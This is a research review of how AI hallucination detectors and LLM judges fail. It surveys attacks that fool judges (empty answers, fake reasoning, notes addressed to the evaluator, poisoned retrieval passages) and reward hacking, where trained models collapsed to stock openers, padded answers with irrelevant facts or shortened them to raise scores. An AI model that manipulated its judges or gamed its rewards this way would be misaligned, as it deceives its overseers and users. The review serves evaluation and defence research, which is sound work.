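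If the vendor reveals token probabilities, the method adds almost no computation because it reuses the samples that semantic entropy already needs. It still misses the most confident errors. Depending on the question set, 21% to 56% of the hallucinations whose samples all fell into one group looked more certain than the median correct answer.

A developer can also train the model itself to vary its answers more. In a pilot test, Li, Dai and Li found that Llama-3-8B gave ten identical outputs for about 12% of its hallucinations. They fine-tuned three small models on several wordings of each correct answer, then trained them to prefer varied sets of answers over repetitive ones. They hoped that a model's answers would then differ only in wording if it had learned the correct answer, and in meaning if it hadn't.

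Across three models and three question sets, the full method raised the AUC of semantic entropy by 2.4 to 10.7 points. Ordinary fine-tuning without the variety also helped, and the full method beat it by only 0.6 to 4.0 points. On average, about half of the gain did not come from diversity. Only someone who can retrain the model can use this defence, and a model that consistently gives a false answer may learn to phrase the same answer in different ways.

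### Checking outside evidence

Token probabilities, paraphrases and diversity training all depend on what one model has learned, and comparing models depends on what several have learned. None of these methods can be relied on to expose a mistake that every model has learned. Checking the answer against an independent source can expose it, because the source may not contain the same mistake.

Outside knowledge can correct a persistent error only if the source contains the missing fact and the system uses it. The three methods Kim and colleagues included that add outside knowledge corrected only about 20% of the persistent errors, though methods without it corrected almost none. The three methods also flagged correctable and persistent errors at similar rates, so they used retrieval on many errors that a paraphrase could have fixed.

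These rates measure how often errors are corrected, and detecting an error should be easier than correcting it. But retrieval again requires a scorer that can tell whether the source supports the answer, and the source itself may be false.

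## Answers that persuade an LLM judge by their form

Filler phrases barely changed the scores of the LLM judge that Ramprasad and Wallace tested. But an LLM judge's instructions and the text it judges are both in ordinary language, so an author can write text that influences the verdict without answering the question.

### What a judge receives and returns

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, describes a judge as a function that takes two inputs, the text to be judged and a context with the instructions, the criteria and sometimes a few worked examples. In practice, a developer puts both into a template.

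*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical judge prompt. It instructs the model to compare only the final answer with a reference answer, and to output NO if the answer is unclear or incomplete. The question, the submitted answer and the reference follow, and the model must reply YES or NO. A faithfulness judge would get a source document instead of the reference answer, and usually a summary instead of the submitted answer.

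A program then reads the verdict from the reply. If the judge gives a number, such as a score from 1 to 100, the program compares it with a threshold. Some developers run the judge several times and take the majority verdict. Others show the judge two answers and ask which is better. This ranks the answers but doesn't flag either as a hallucination.

The model receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens. Labels and quotation marks show where the judged text begins and ends, but its author can imitate them because they are also text. Only the model's training leads it to treat one passage as an instruction and another as material to assess. AlignScore's input contains no instructions, so an author can raise its score with misleading wording but not with a command to give a higher one.

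### Answers with no content

Zhao and colleagues tested LLM judges with ten answers that have no content: a blank space, three punctuation marks, and six short phrases, some not in English, that introduce a solution without giving one. They submitted each as the answer to 18,252 questions from five sets, ranging from grade-school maths to general reasoning. The prompt always included the correct reference answer, so the judge should have rejected them all.

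The paper calls each acceptance a false positive because the judge outputs YES, but for a hallucination detector it is a false negative, because it misses a hallucination. The last row of the table shows results for the paper's own judge, retrained to resist such answers.

| Judge | Average acceptance rate | Highest rate for one answer on one question set |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
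| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM-7B (retrained) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

On grade-school maths, GPT-4o accepted a blank space as a correct answer 35.9% of the time and a lone colon 24.4% of the time. (Zhao and colleagues give a rate of up to 35% for punctuation, but that figure is for the blank space.) GPT-4o most often accepted a promise to work through the problem step by step.

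In the Qwen2.5 family, the judges with 7 and 14 billion parameters rarely accepted empty answers and judged well, while the larger ones, with 32 and 72 billion, accepted more empty answers. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a large model solves the question itself, finds that its own solution matches the reference, and outputs YES without considering the submitted answer.

To test this, they removed the question from the prompt. Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to zero on grade-school maths, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of open-ended reasoning questions, so the hypothesis probably explains only part of the problem.

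Zhao and colleagues also had judges reason step by step and took the majority of five verdicts. That lowered the average rate for Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%.

### The training run behind the discovery

Zhao and colleagues found the problem while training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions. Qwen2.5-72B judged whether each answer matched the reference, and the smaller model got a reward for every YES. During training, the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The trained model then replied to 94% of 5,000 new questions with the same two-word opener and nothing else. The judge marked about 90% of the model's replies as correct.

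The training process had no information about the judge beyond its verdicts, yet it found an input that fooled the judge almost every time. Anyone who reads a few outputs will notice a collapse this complete, but a model that learned to write wrong answers of normal length in a persuasive form would be much harder to catch.

To build a more robust judge, Zhao and colleagues started with 160,000 answers that Qwen2.5-72B had already graded. They added 20,000 solutions written by GPT-4o-mini, keeping only the first sentence of each, such as a statement that solving the problem requires finding the mode and the median. They labelled all of these NO. After fine-tuning on both sets, Qwen2.5-7B accepted only 0.1% of the empty answers, none of which had appeared in its training data. On 500 ordinary answers, it agreed with human verdicts as well as GPT-4o did.

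Ordinary training in answer checking accounts for most of the drop from 12.6%. An earlier judge, trained from the same base model on just the 160,000 graded answers, already had an average acceptance rate of 1.1%. The 20,000 extra examples mainly lowered the highest rate, from 11.5% to 2.9%. Zhao and colleagues did not test the retrained judge on other kinds of persuasion, such as a closing claim that the author has verified the solution.

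### From answer checking to faithfulness

These rates come from checking answers against a short reference, and they probably overstate the risk for a judge that checks summaries against a source. Accepting an empty answer inflates the score, but an empty answer makes no false claim, so accepting it doesn't show that the judge would miss a false claim in a full-length text. A summary judge usually has no question to solve, so if judges accept empty answers because they solve the question themselves, much of the problem should disappear for summaries. A chatbot that checks its answers against retrieved documents is closer to Zhao and colleagues' setup, because its judge does see a question.

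The filler experiment tested faithfulness scoring, but with stock phrases that nobody had tuned to exploit the way a judge follows instructions. It shows that GPT-4o-mini is good at ignoring irrelevant wording, but it doesn't test whether text written to manipulate the model would change its scores.

### Borrowed authority and notes to the judge

An answer can look well supported because it cites papers, sets out its reasoning in steps, or is long. Al Masoud and colleagues describe CALM, a framework that adds such features to an answer one at a time and checks whether the verdict changes. It covers twelve biases, including authority and length. Invented citations are hard to detect because a real citation is a good reason to trust an answer, and a judge without search can't check whether the cited work exists. They should be easier for a faithfulness judge to detect, since it only has to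 check whether the source contains the claim.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, tested 15 attacks on judges across eight tasks, including summarising news articles. The Fake Reasoning attack succeeded on 80% to 95% of the summaries, depending on which of four small open models acted as judge. The Combined Attack, which uses several tricks in one response, had the same range. They found judges harder to attack on maths and factual recall, and they suggest that judges of translations and summaries rely more on surface features such as fluency.

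These figures are the closest available to faithfulness scoring, but the attacks aimed to raise scores in general, not specifically to hide unsupported claims. The four judges were also small models that are now old.

The most direct approach is to write instructions to the judge in the answer. Al Masoud and colleagues report a test in which such instructions succeeded, on average, 50% to 68% of the time against open models and 27% to 44% of the time against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. In another study they cover, researchers used a small open model to find phrases as short as four words that raised scores. The phrases also worked on larger models, including GPT-3.5, and worked better when the judge scored one text alone than when it compared two.

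The leading models of 2026 resist a simple version of this attack. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) had judges choose the better of two answers, then added a note addressed to the evaluator at the end of the worse one. The note reversed 0.4% of correct verdicts by Claude Opus 5.5, 1.1% by GPT-5.6 with reasoning, and 2.3% each by GPT-5.6 without reasoning and the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5. It reversed 77.3% of correct verdicts by Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model.

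Subramanian also tested 14 decision models, which take little compute to run because they return a probability without generating text. The note reversed between 0% and 49% of each model's correct verdicts. Mercury-Decide, the most vulnerable, was also the most accurate of the 14 on one of the two benchmarks used in the attack, so a developer can't infer robustness from accuracy.

The low rates for the leading models come from a test that used pairwise comparison, which is harder to manipulate than a single score, and that didn't measure faithfulness. An attacker who could try many notes against one judge would probably succeed more often.

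Polished writing still influences these newer judges. On another benchmark, GPT-5.6 without reasoning lost 11.3 points of accuracy when the worse answer was more elaborate, and most of the decision models lost between 15 and 33 points. So a long, well-organised answer may mislead a current judge more effectively than a message to the judge.

### Checking against a false reference

Liu, Kondo and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems*, propose a test for answers that a judge accepts regardless of what the reference contains. They call these blind attacks, because the author writes them without knowing the correct answer. In their notation, q is the question, a the reference and â the submitted answer, and the judge's verdict satisfies

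verdict(q, â, a) ⟂ a | q, â

which means that once the question and the submission are fixed, changing the reference makes no difference to the verdict. To detect this, the developer runs the judge twice, once with the true reference and once with a deliberately false one. An honest correct answer should pass only the first check, so a submission that passes both is an attack.

One question asks which city hosted the 2002 Winter Olympics, and the reference answer is Salt Lake City. The false reference can be any unrelated word, such as "Penguin".

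| Submission | True reference | False reference | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence naming Salt Lake City | Accept | Reject | Correct |
| "Denver" | Reject | Not needed | Wrong |
| The question again, slightly reworded | Accept | Accept | Attack |

Liu and colleagues tried this on 600 questions from six datasets, pairing each question with a correct answer, a wrong answer and a reworded version of the question. The next table shows the share of reworded questions and correct answers that each judge accepted, first with the true reference alone and then with both checks.

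| Judge | Reworded questions | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 99.8% → 0.2% | 98.5% → 98.5% |
| GPT-4o | 95.8% → 0.3% | 97.8% → 94.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.2% → 0.2% | 97.7% → 95.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 61.8% → 21.2% | 90.2% → 87.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 77.7% → 44.2% | 89.0% → 75.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.2% → 5.5% | 89.3% → 20.2% |

With the three stronger OpenAI models, the second check removed almost all of the attacks and lowered the acceptance rate for correct answers by at most about three points. It worked less well with weaker judges. Llama-3.1-8B often accepted correct answers even when it compared them with the false reference, so the rule discarded most of them as attacks.

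The high rates in the first check are partly due to the prompt's instruction to accept any input that "aligns with the question". A reworded question arguably does, so a judge that follows the prompt closely will accept it. This may be why the more capable models accepted more reworded questions. The prompt for the second check has a similar clause that explicitly covers rephrased questions, so the nearly perfect detection may not carry over to a better prompt.

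Liu and colleagues tested only reworded questions, and the method may not catch the empty answers from Zhao and colleagues' experiment. Suppose a judge receives a colon as the answer to the Olympics question and, as Zhao and colleagues suspect, solves the question itself. It accepts the colon in the first check because its own solution matches "Salt Lake City", and rejects the colon in the second because its solution doesn't match "Penguin". The rule would then classify the colon as correct.

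The method would also miss a false answer that is close to the truth. If a judge overlooks one wrong digit in a date, it will accept the answer when comparing it with the true date and reject it when comparing it with "Penguin", and the method will again count this as correct.

Counterfactual evaluation also needs trusted reference answers. Developers have them for benchmarks and some training data, but rarely for the questions that users ask a chatbot. To test faithfulness, a developer could replace the source with an unrelated document and check whether the judge still accepts the summary. This might expose a summary that the judge would accept whatever the source contains, but not a single false sentence in an otherwise accurate summary, because the judge would correctly reject the whole summary when comparing it with the wrong document.

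### Filters, prompts and panels

Defences that need no reference either screen the answer before the judge reads it or change the judge. The simplest is a list of banned phrases, but it would soon be out of date because attackers could find new ones. Zhao and colleagues searched 1.5 million short texts for phrases similar to their openers, and GPT-4o accepted one of the new phrases as a correct answer to half of the grade-school maths problems.

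A more general filter measures perplexity, which is how improbable a text is according to a language model. It is meant to catch strange strings, but a persuasive answer can be ordinary text. Li and colleagues tested two perplexity filters on a mix of attacked and untouched responses, and the filters classified 48% and 51% correctly, about the same as guessing.

A language model prompted to look for attacks did better, at 66%, but it missed about a third of the attacks and, judging by its precision, flagged about a third of the untouched responses. It caught only 13% of the responses from AdvEval, an attack that repeatedly rewrites a text using feedback from language models.

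Retokenisation splits the words of an answer into different tokens, which can break an attack that depends on exact wording. On average, the 15 attacks succeeded 16.7% of the time against this defence, compared with more than 60% against three defences that add delimiters or extra instructions. Thirteen of the attacks averaged under 5%, but the Combined Attack still succeeded every time and an attack called Empty succeeded 90% of the time. An attacker who knows about the defence will choose one of these two. Retokenisation can also make a judge less accurate on honest answers.

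Changing the judge's prompt takes almost no effort and can greatly change how often an attack succeeds. One attack on translations succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B 6.7% of the time with a plain prompt and 73.3% with a template from Google. Against Mistral-7B, it succeeded 37.5% of the time with the plain prompt and 96.3% with a prompt from a popular benchmark. Li and colleagues improved the benchmark prompt by changing one part at a time and keeping the changes that lowered the success rate, which fell to 14.2% for Mistral-7B. The new prompt also helped against two other attacks and on other language pairs, but they developed and tested it only on translation.

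Al Masoud and colleagues cover a study in which the strongest defence was a panel of seven models with different architectures. Attacks succeeded against the panel 10% to 19% of the time, compared with 32% to 67% against single defences.

A panel of judges helps only if most of its members usually resist the attack. If an attack fools each of seven judges 30% of the time, independently, it fools a majority 13% of the time. If it fools each judge 60% of the time, it fools a majority 71% of the time, which is worse than using one judge. Real judges aren't independent, though. In the same study, attacks developed on one open model worked on another 50% to 63% of the time.

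A panel of seven also costs about seven times as much to run as a single judge of the same size. Its members all read the same source, so the panel gives no protection if that source is false.

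## False sources, and judges that overrule the source

An answer that repeats a false source should get a high faithfulness score. The scorer has then worked as designed, but the reader still gets a false answer. An LLM judge can also fail by relying on its parametric knowledge (what it learned in training) instead of the source. It may then accept a claim that the source doesn't support.

### Four combinations of source and claim

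Suppose a chatbot retrieves a passage about the location of the Eiffel Tower and answers from it.

| Passage | Answer | Correct faithfulness verdict | Correct factuality verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| True (Paris) | Supported (Paris) | Pass | Pass |
| True (Paris) | Unsupported (Madrid) | Flag | Flag |
| False (Madrid) | Supported (Madrid) | Pass | Flag |
| False (Madrid) | Unsupported (Paris) | Flag | Pass |

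The two verdicts agree when the passage is true but are opposites when it is false, so a single score for an answer about a false passage has to be wrong by one of the two standards. The table leaves out answers about things the passage doesn't mention, such as the tower's height. Those are unsupported whether or not the passage is true.

*Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) presents a faithfulness checker that can miss errors if the retrieved passages consistently support them. The paper describes this limit as an intentional design choice.

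### What a model does with altered passages

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) measured how a small chatbot responds when someone edits its passages after retrieval. The system used a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B and retrieved three passages per question, mostly from a fact-checking dataset. The prompt told the model to answer only from those passages or to reply "Not enough information". Simple rules swapped a name, changed a number or inserted a negation in up to three passages.

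The rules often had nothing to change, so Fasolino sorted the runs by the number of passages altered. The runs with no altered passages serve as a control.

| Passages altered | Runs | Correct answers lost | False value repeated | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 418 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 511 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 289 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 105 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

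The "correct answers lost" column covers only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passages, and it counts refusals as losses, so it is not the share of false answers. The model repeated a false value much less often, in about 139 of the 905 runs with an altered passage. In 57.6% of those 139 runs it also declined to commit to an answer, which leaves about 60 runs, or 6.5% of the 905, in which it gave the false value without a disclaimer.

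Fasolino did not run a faithfulness scorer on these answers, so we can only infer that they would score well. The inference is fairly safe for answers that copy the passage, since a passage that puts the tower in Madrid implies that the tower is there. An earlier version of the study measured how many words the answers shared with the passages to find unsupported answers. Fasolino withdrew that measure, partly because it counted copied falsehoods as well supported.

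One altered passage could be enough for a high score even if the other two contradict it, because SummaC's basic version and MiniCheck both score text against only the best-matching passage.

In a control where the model had no passages and could use its own knowledge, it answered 83.7% of questions correctly, compared with 77.6% when it had the unaltered passages. In another control, with three true but irrelevant passages, it declined to answer in all 147 runs. Telling the model to use only the source can therefore prevent unsupported claims, but it also stops the model from correcting a false source. The study covers one small model and 37 distinct questions, mostly on famous subjects, and nobody checked the automatic labels by hand.

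*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence on faithfulness scores. Nine open models turned short data records about Czech and Slovak subjects into sentences. Some records were true, and others had names, places or dates swapped to make them false. Kimi K3, a recent model acting as judge, rated the sentences for faithfulness from 1 to 5. Sentences from true records averaged 4.49 and those from false records 4.44. For the largest models, the averages were 4.94 and 4.92. False text should score about as high as true text, as it did here, because faithfulness measures whether the text matches its source.

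The models occasionally corrected the false source instead of repeating it. When given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, which is true but unfaithful to the source.

### Helpful evidence beside false evidence

A chatbot usually retrieves several documents, and some of them may be correct. Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence in the Health Domain*, tested how much the correct ones help by giving GPT-4.1 different mixtures of documents and measuring how often its answer agreed with the medical consensus. The most effective false documents were those a language model had written from scratch to argue for the wrong answer.

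The table shows results for 27 general health questions, worded so that the user already leaned towards the correct answer.

| Documents provided | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 92.5% |
| One helpful | 97.4% |
| One false | 1.7% |
| One helpful, then one false | 39.1% |
| One false, then one helpful | 45.0% |
| Ten passages, eight of them helpful | 100% |
| Ten passages, eight of them false | 4.35% |

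Adding one helpful document restored fewer than half of the correct answers, so the model did much worse with the mixed pair than with no documents. Its accuracy recovered fully only when most passages were helpful. False documents misled the model less on 22 questions about COVID-19, perhaps because its developers had paid more attention to that subject.

When a ranking model chose the ten passages, about 94% of them came from the machine-written false documents, and only 17.3% of answers were correct. This is partly because such documents made up about 77% of the test collection. A real collection would usually contain a much smaller share, though an attacker needs to dominate only the results for one question.

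Amirshahi and colleagues measured whether answers were correct, not whether they were faithful to the documents. In a mixed pair, one document supports the right answer and the other supports the wrong one, so a scorer that scores an answer against its best-matching document should pass either answer.

### Judges that trust their own knowledge

Ramprasad and Wallace also tested whether their GPT-4o-mini judge, the scorer that had resisted filler best, would overrule the source. They used ConflictBank, a dataset that pairs each claim from Wikipedia with a false variant, made by substituting a detail, and a version of the source rewritten to agree with that variant. A judge that relies on the source should prefer the true claim when given the original source and the false variant when given the rewritten one.

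The judge scored the unsupported claim above the supported one in 0.2% of cases with the original sources and in about 3% with the rewritten sources, where the unsupported claim was the true one. The average gap between the two scores also narrowed with the rewritten sources, by more than chance would explain.

The 3% is the rate of wrong rankings, not the share of unsupported claims a detector would pass. If the supported claim scores 0.9 and the unsupported one 0.7, the ranking is right, but both pass a threshold of 0.5. If the supported claim scores 0.2 and the unsupported one 0.3, the ranking is wrong, but neither passes. A detector could therefore accept well over or well under 3% of unsupported claims. The result does show that this judge's own knowledge affects its scores, though rarely by enough to reverse a ranking.

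In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) directly measured how often judges accept false references in question answering. They replaced correct reference answers with false ones and told 13 judges to grade answers against the reference provided. The table gives error rates on one set of general-knowledge questions, where each false reference was a random answer of the same type (for example, one person's name replaced with another's).

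| Judge | Accepted a true answer that contradicts the reference | Rejected a false answer that matches the reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.4% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.2% | 49.7% |
| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 25.9% | 45.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 35.4% | 25.1% |

With the original references, these judges accepted 1.5% to 11.9% of the answers that contradicted the reference and rejected at most 5.5% of those that matched it. By the standard of faithfulness, the first column shows misses and the second shows false alarms. False alarms were the larger problem for three of the five judges.

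Random references can be absurd, and a judge might reasonably treat such a reference as a likely mistake. One named the actor Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. With plausible false references, the rate in the first column fell to 3.0% for GPT-5 and 26.6% for Qwen. On science questions with random references, however, Qwen accepted 76.9% of the true answers that it should have rejected.

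The judges did understand the task. When the false reference matched a judge's own answer, its accuracy was almost the same as with the original reference. This fits Zhao and colleagues' suspicion that large judges answer the question themselves.

In all these tests, the answer that the judge wrongly accepted was true, so it would not have misled a reader. The danger arises when the source is right and the judge's knowledge is out of date. Suppose a shop cuts its refund period from 60 days to 30, but a chatbot still promises 60. A judge that relies on the old policy could accept the false promise. Lee and colleagues found that judges followed the reference more readily on questions whose answers change quickly, which is somewhat reassuring. Judges may follow it less readily when a fact has changed recently after staying the same for decades.

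### Checking where a source comes from

*AuditKIT* (2026) describes ways to check retrieved documents without a language model. These include checking whether each document was current on the date of the decision, whether the user had the right to see it, and whether the citations exist and support the answer. If a check can't decide, it returns "unknown" instead of a score.

Such checks would catch the out-of-date refund policy if the chatbot had retrieved it. A developer could also compare each passage in the prompt with a stored copy, which would expose edits made after retrieval, like Fasolino's. But a current, authorised and correctly cited document can still be false, and it will match its stored copy.

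### Comparing sources with each other

Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy RAG*, combine faithfulness with a check on the documents themselves. Their trust score is

T = 0.4F + 0.35C + 0.25(1 − P)

where F measures how well the documents imply the answer, C how well the documents agree, and P how likely it is that someone has tampered with them. The system flags anything below 0.5.

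They tested it on runs of 100 questions with about 15 altered documents in each. F alone caught none of the altered cases, as expected of a faithfulness score. The full system caught 40% of a mixture of attacks and raised no false alarms. With so few altered cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 20% to 64%. It may also be somewhat higher for altered documents the system retrieved, because those it didn't retrieve still counted as misses.

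The average combines very different detection rates for different attacks. The system caught every document that contained an instruction to the model, which is similar to writing notes to a judge. It caught 53% of documents with an added contradictory statement, 20% of those with subtle false qualifiers, and none of those with swapped names or numbers.

The formula helps explain the last result. P averaged about 0.32 for swapped documents. If a document with that P fully supports the answer, F is 1 and T is at least 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.68 = 0.57, even when C is zero. An answer can therefore pass without any agreement between documents. Detection rose from 0% to 40% only when Giri and colleagues added a rule that cuts T sharply if P exceeds 0.70, so the test gives little evidence that comparing documents works by itself.

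Comparison also requires independent sources. Giri and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers planted five passages per question in a collection of millions and succeeded about 90% of the time. A system that retrieves five passages might then compare only the planted ones and find that they all agree. Taking the comparison documents from a separate, trusted collection should help, but the attacker may have tampered with that one too, and honest websites often copy each other's mistakes.

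### Reporting two scores

If a developer reports faithfulness and factuality separately, readers can see whether an output is faithful, factual, both or neither. Averaging the two scores would give a faithful falsehood and an unfaithful truth the same 50%. The factuality score has to come from other evidence, because checking against the same false source would only measure faithfulness again.

A faithfulness score can mislead when used alone. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a model that received no documents scored 0.978, while systems that retrieved documents scored between 0.893 and 0.902. The scoring tool penalised only claims that contradicted the source, and the model without documents had no source to contradict. A scorer that also fails unsupported claims, as *AuditKIT* does, would avoid this mistake, but it would still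 pass a false claim supported by a false source.

### Testing judges on false sources

Ramprasad and Wallace recommend that benchmarks include fiction, misinformation and controversial claims, to show whether a judge relies on the source or on what it learned in training. Ordinary benchmarks can miss the difference. In the general-knowledge test, GPT-4o graded 96.5% of answers correctly when given the original references, but about 59% when given the random false ones.

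The choice of judge can also distort research on other models. Kochelka and colleagues found that Kimi K3's ratings were higher than human ones overall, by 0.35 points for true records but only 0.16 for false ones. That difference of 0.19 is much larger than the 0.05-point gap between Kimi K3's ratings of the two kinds of text, so even that small gap may come from the judge. With a second judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, the gap was 0.18. A researcher who used only DeepSeek might have concluded that the models were resisting false data.

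A test of this kind helps a developer choose a judge but doesn't improve the judge. Lee and colleagues told GPT-4o to rely only on the reference. On the general-knowledge questions, this reduced the accuracy lost to random false references from 37.3 to 22.5 points. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 40.3 points, though it helped when the false references were plausible. They suggest fine-tuning judges on examples where the reference contradicts what the judge believes, but they did not try it.

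## Models trained against a detector, and detectors trained on what fools them

Lee and colleagues suggest fine-tuning judges on the cases they get wrong, which is a form of adversarial training. Developers also use a detector's score to train the model that writes the text, usually to make it hallucinate less. If the detector overrates some kinds of text, the model learns to write them, although nobody intended that.

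In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a program gives each output a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. This repeats over thousands of prompts, so a small difference in reward can change the model's behaviour a lot.

Most of the experiments below use a version called GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt and the training compares each reward with the group's average:

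advantage(i) = R(i) − (R(1) + R(2) + … + R(N)) / N

Suppose a model writes four summaries that all contain the same false sentence. Three score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6, and the fourth, which also contains filler, scores 0.9. The average is 0.65, so the fourth summary has an advantage of +0.25 and the others have negative advantages. Training therefore makes filler more likely.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) defines reward hacking as a model raising the reward it trains on while the true objective falls. Score inflation is slightly broader because it includes any case where the score rises more than truthfulness does.

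### True facts about the wrong subject

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* describes one of the most thorough attempts to use a factuality scorer, in this case VeriScore, as a reward. The standard version of VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, so the researchers wrote a parallel version that took under five seconds.

One shortcut was to raise precision by writing less, as Min and colleagues had warned. Rewarding detail as well led to a different shortcut. Asked who Leon Wildes was, an early model said he was an immigration attorney, offered to explain immigration law instead, and listed many correct facts about it. The answer was detailed and precise but had almost nothing to do with Wildes.

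Their reward therefore has three parts:

R = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW

Here T is the number of claims in the answer and F is the number that VeriScore labels as supported. W is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The constants λ and μ weight detail and relevance. Answers in the wrong format get −1.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained with several sets of weights and tested on six benchmarks. The win rate comes from GPT-4o's comparison of the trained models' answers with those of the original model.

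| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

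The model with the highest precision had the lowest win rate. It added general statements that were true but didn't address the question. A developer who looked only at VeriScore would have picked it.

The precision-only reward didn't make answers less detailed, perhaps because of the extra 1 in the denominator. A single correct claim earns only 1/2, while fifty earn 50/51, or 0.98. Amatya and colleagues point out that the formula therefore favours more claims even when λ is zero.

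The researchers chose precision and relevance for their main model. Some of its gain is probably real, because unsupported claims fell by half, which the model couldn't have achieved just by adding true statements. But it may also have replaced false details with vaguer statements. Asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the original model invented a figure for annual emergency visits. The trained model left the figure out and called the department one of the busiest in the city. That is an improvement, but the answer also says the hospital's location makes it easily accessible to a large population, which tells the reader very little.

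Nobody checked these results by hand. The researchers used different models for training and evaluation, but both sets ran VeriScore's procedure, so a claim type that the procedure overrates would inflate both the training and evaluation scores. The relevance judge also has limits, since with λ at 0.1 the win rate fell below 50% again even though relevance was still part of the reward.

The same problem appeared when the researchers used DPO instead of reinforcement learning with live scores. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers, which VeriScore had ranked in advance. They paired only answers of similar length, because the more factual answer tends to be shorter and the model would otherwise learn to write less. Precision reached 67.8%, about the same as for the main model, but the win rate was only 37.8%.

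When Amatya and colleagues retrained the method, which they call FactGRPO, precision on biographies rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, and the number of supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. They used a tenth of the original training steps, so this is weak evidence about the full method. They confirmed that the reward rises with the number of true but irrelevant claims, but their run does not show that training increased them. Such claims appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, the lowest share among the methods that wrote long answers (the highest was 46%).

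### Answers that say less

Padding no longer helps if the reward requires every sentence to pass. *Only Say What You Know* describes a binary reward that penalises any factual inconsistency, and calls the signal sparse but robust. But longer texts are more likely to contain a sentence that fails, so the model can increase its reward by writing shorter ones.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, measured this effect in two small models. Their strict reward was 1 if an LLM judge found no unsupported sentences and 0 otherwise. To measure what the answers left out, they had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash list the points a good answer should contain. Their combined reward weighted full support at 0.5, coverage of those points at 0.4 and a judge's preference at 0.1.

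| Model and reward | Fully supported answers | Coverage score | Factual sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, strict | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, combined | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, untrained | 20.6% | 36.4% | 19.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, strict | 51.2% | 16.3% | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, combined | 38.2% | 46.1% | 17.8 |

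The strict reward roughly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but much of that gain may come from length alone. On FACTS Grounding, one of the four benchmarks behind these averages, Qwen3-4B's share rose from 45.7% to 85.5% according to one judge, while its answers shrank from 9.7 factual sentences to 4.6. If each sentence had kept its old chance of being supported, shortening alone would have raised the share to about 69%, which is more than half of the gain. (This assumes that errors fall independently and that all answers have the average length, so it is only a rough estimate.)

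In early runs with the DeepSeek model, answers shrank so quickly that Wang and colleagues added a penalty for very short ones. In Zhao and colleagues' training run, answers shrank even further, to two-word openers. A minimum length prevents this, but the coverage scores show that a model can still leave out the hard parts of a question. The combined reward restored coverage but lost some of the gain in support.

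A model can also avoid errors by refusing to answer. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), human evaluators found that a trained Qwen3-4B refused about 30% of FActScore's questions. Refusing is a good response if the model knows nothing about the person in the question, but not if it could have given a few correct facts.

In Amatya and colleagues' comparison, the method with the highest precision on biographies was FAITH, whose reward suits questions with one-word answers. Its precision was 37.4%, compared with 35.1% for the untrained model, but its biographies contained an average of only 0.6 claims.

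Developers often penalise long answers to prevent padding. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes such a penalty along with a reward for general quality. But the right length depends on the question, so penalising either short or long answers will sometimes lower the reward of a good answer.

### When training amplifies a detector's errors

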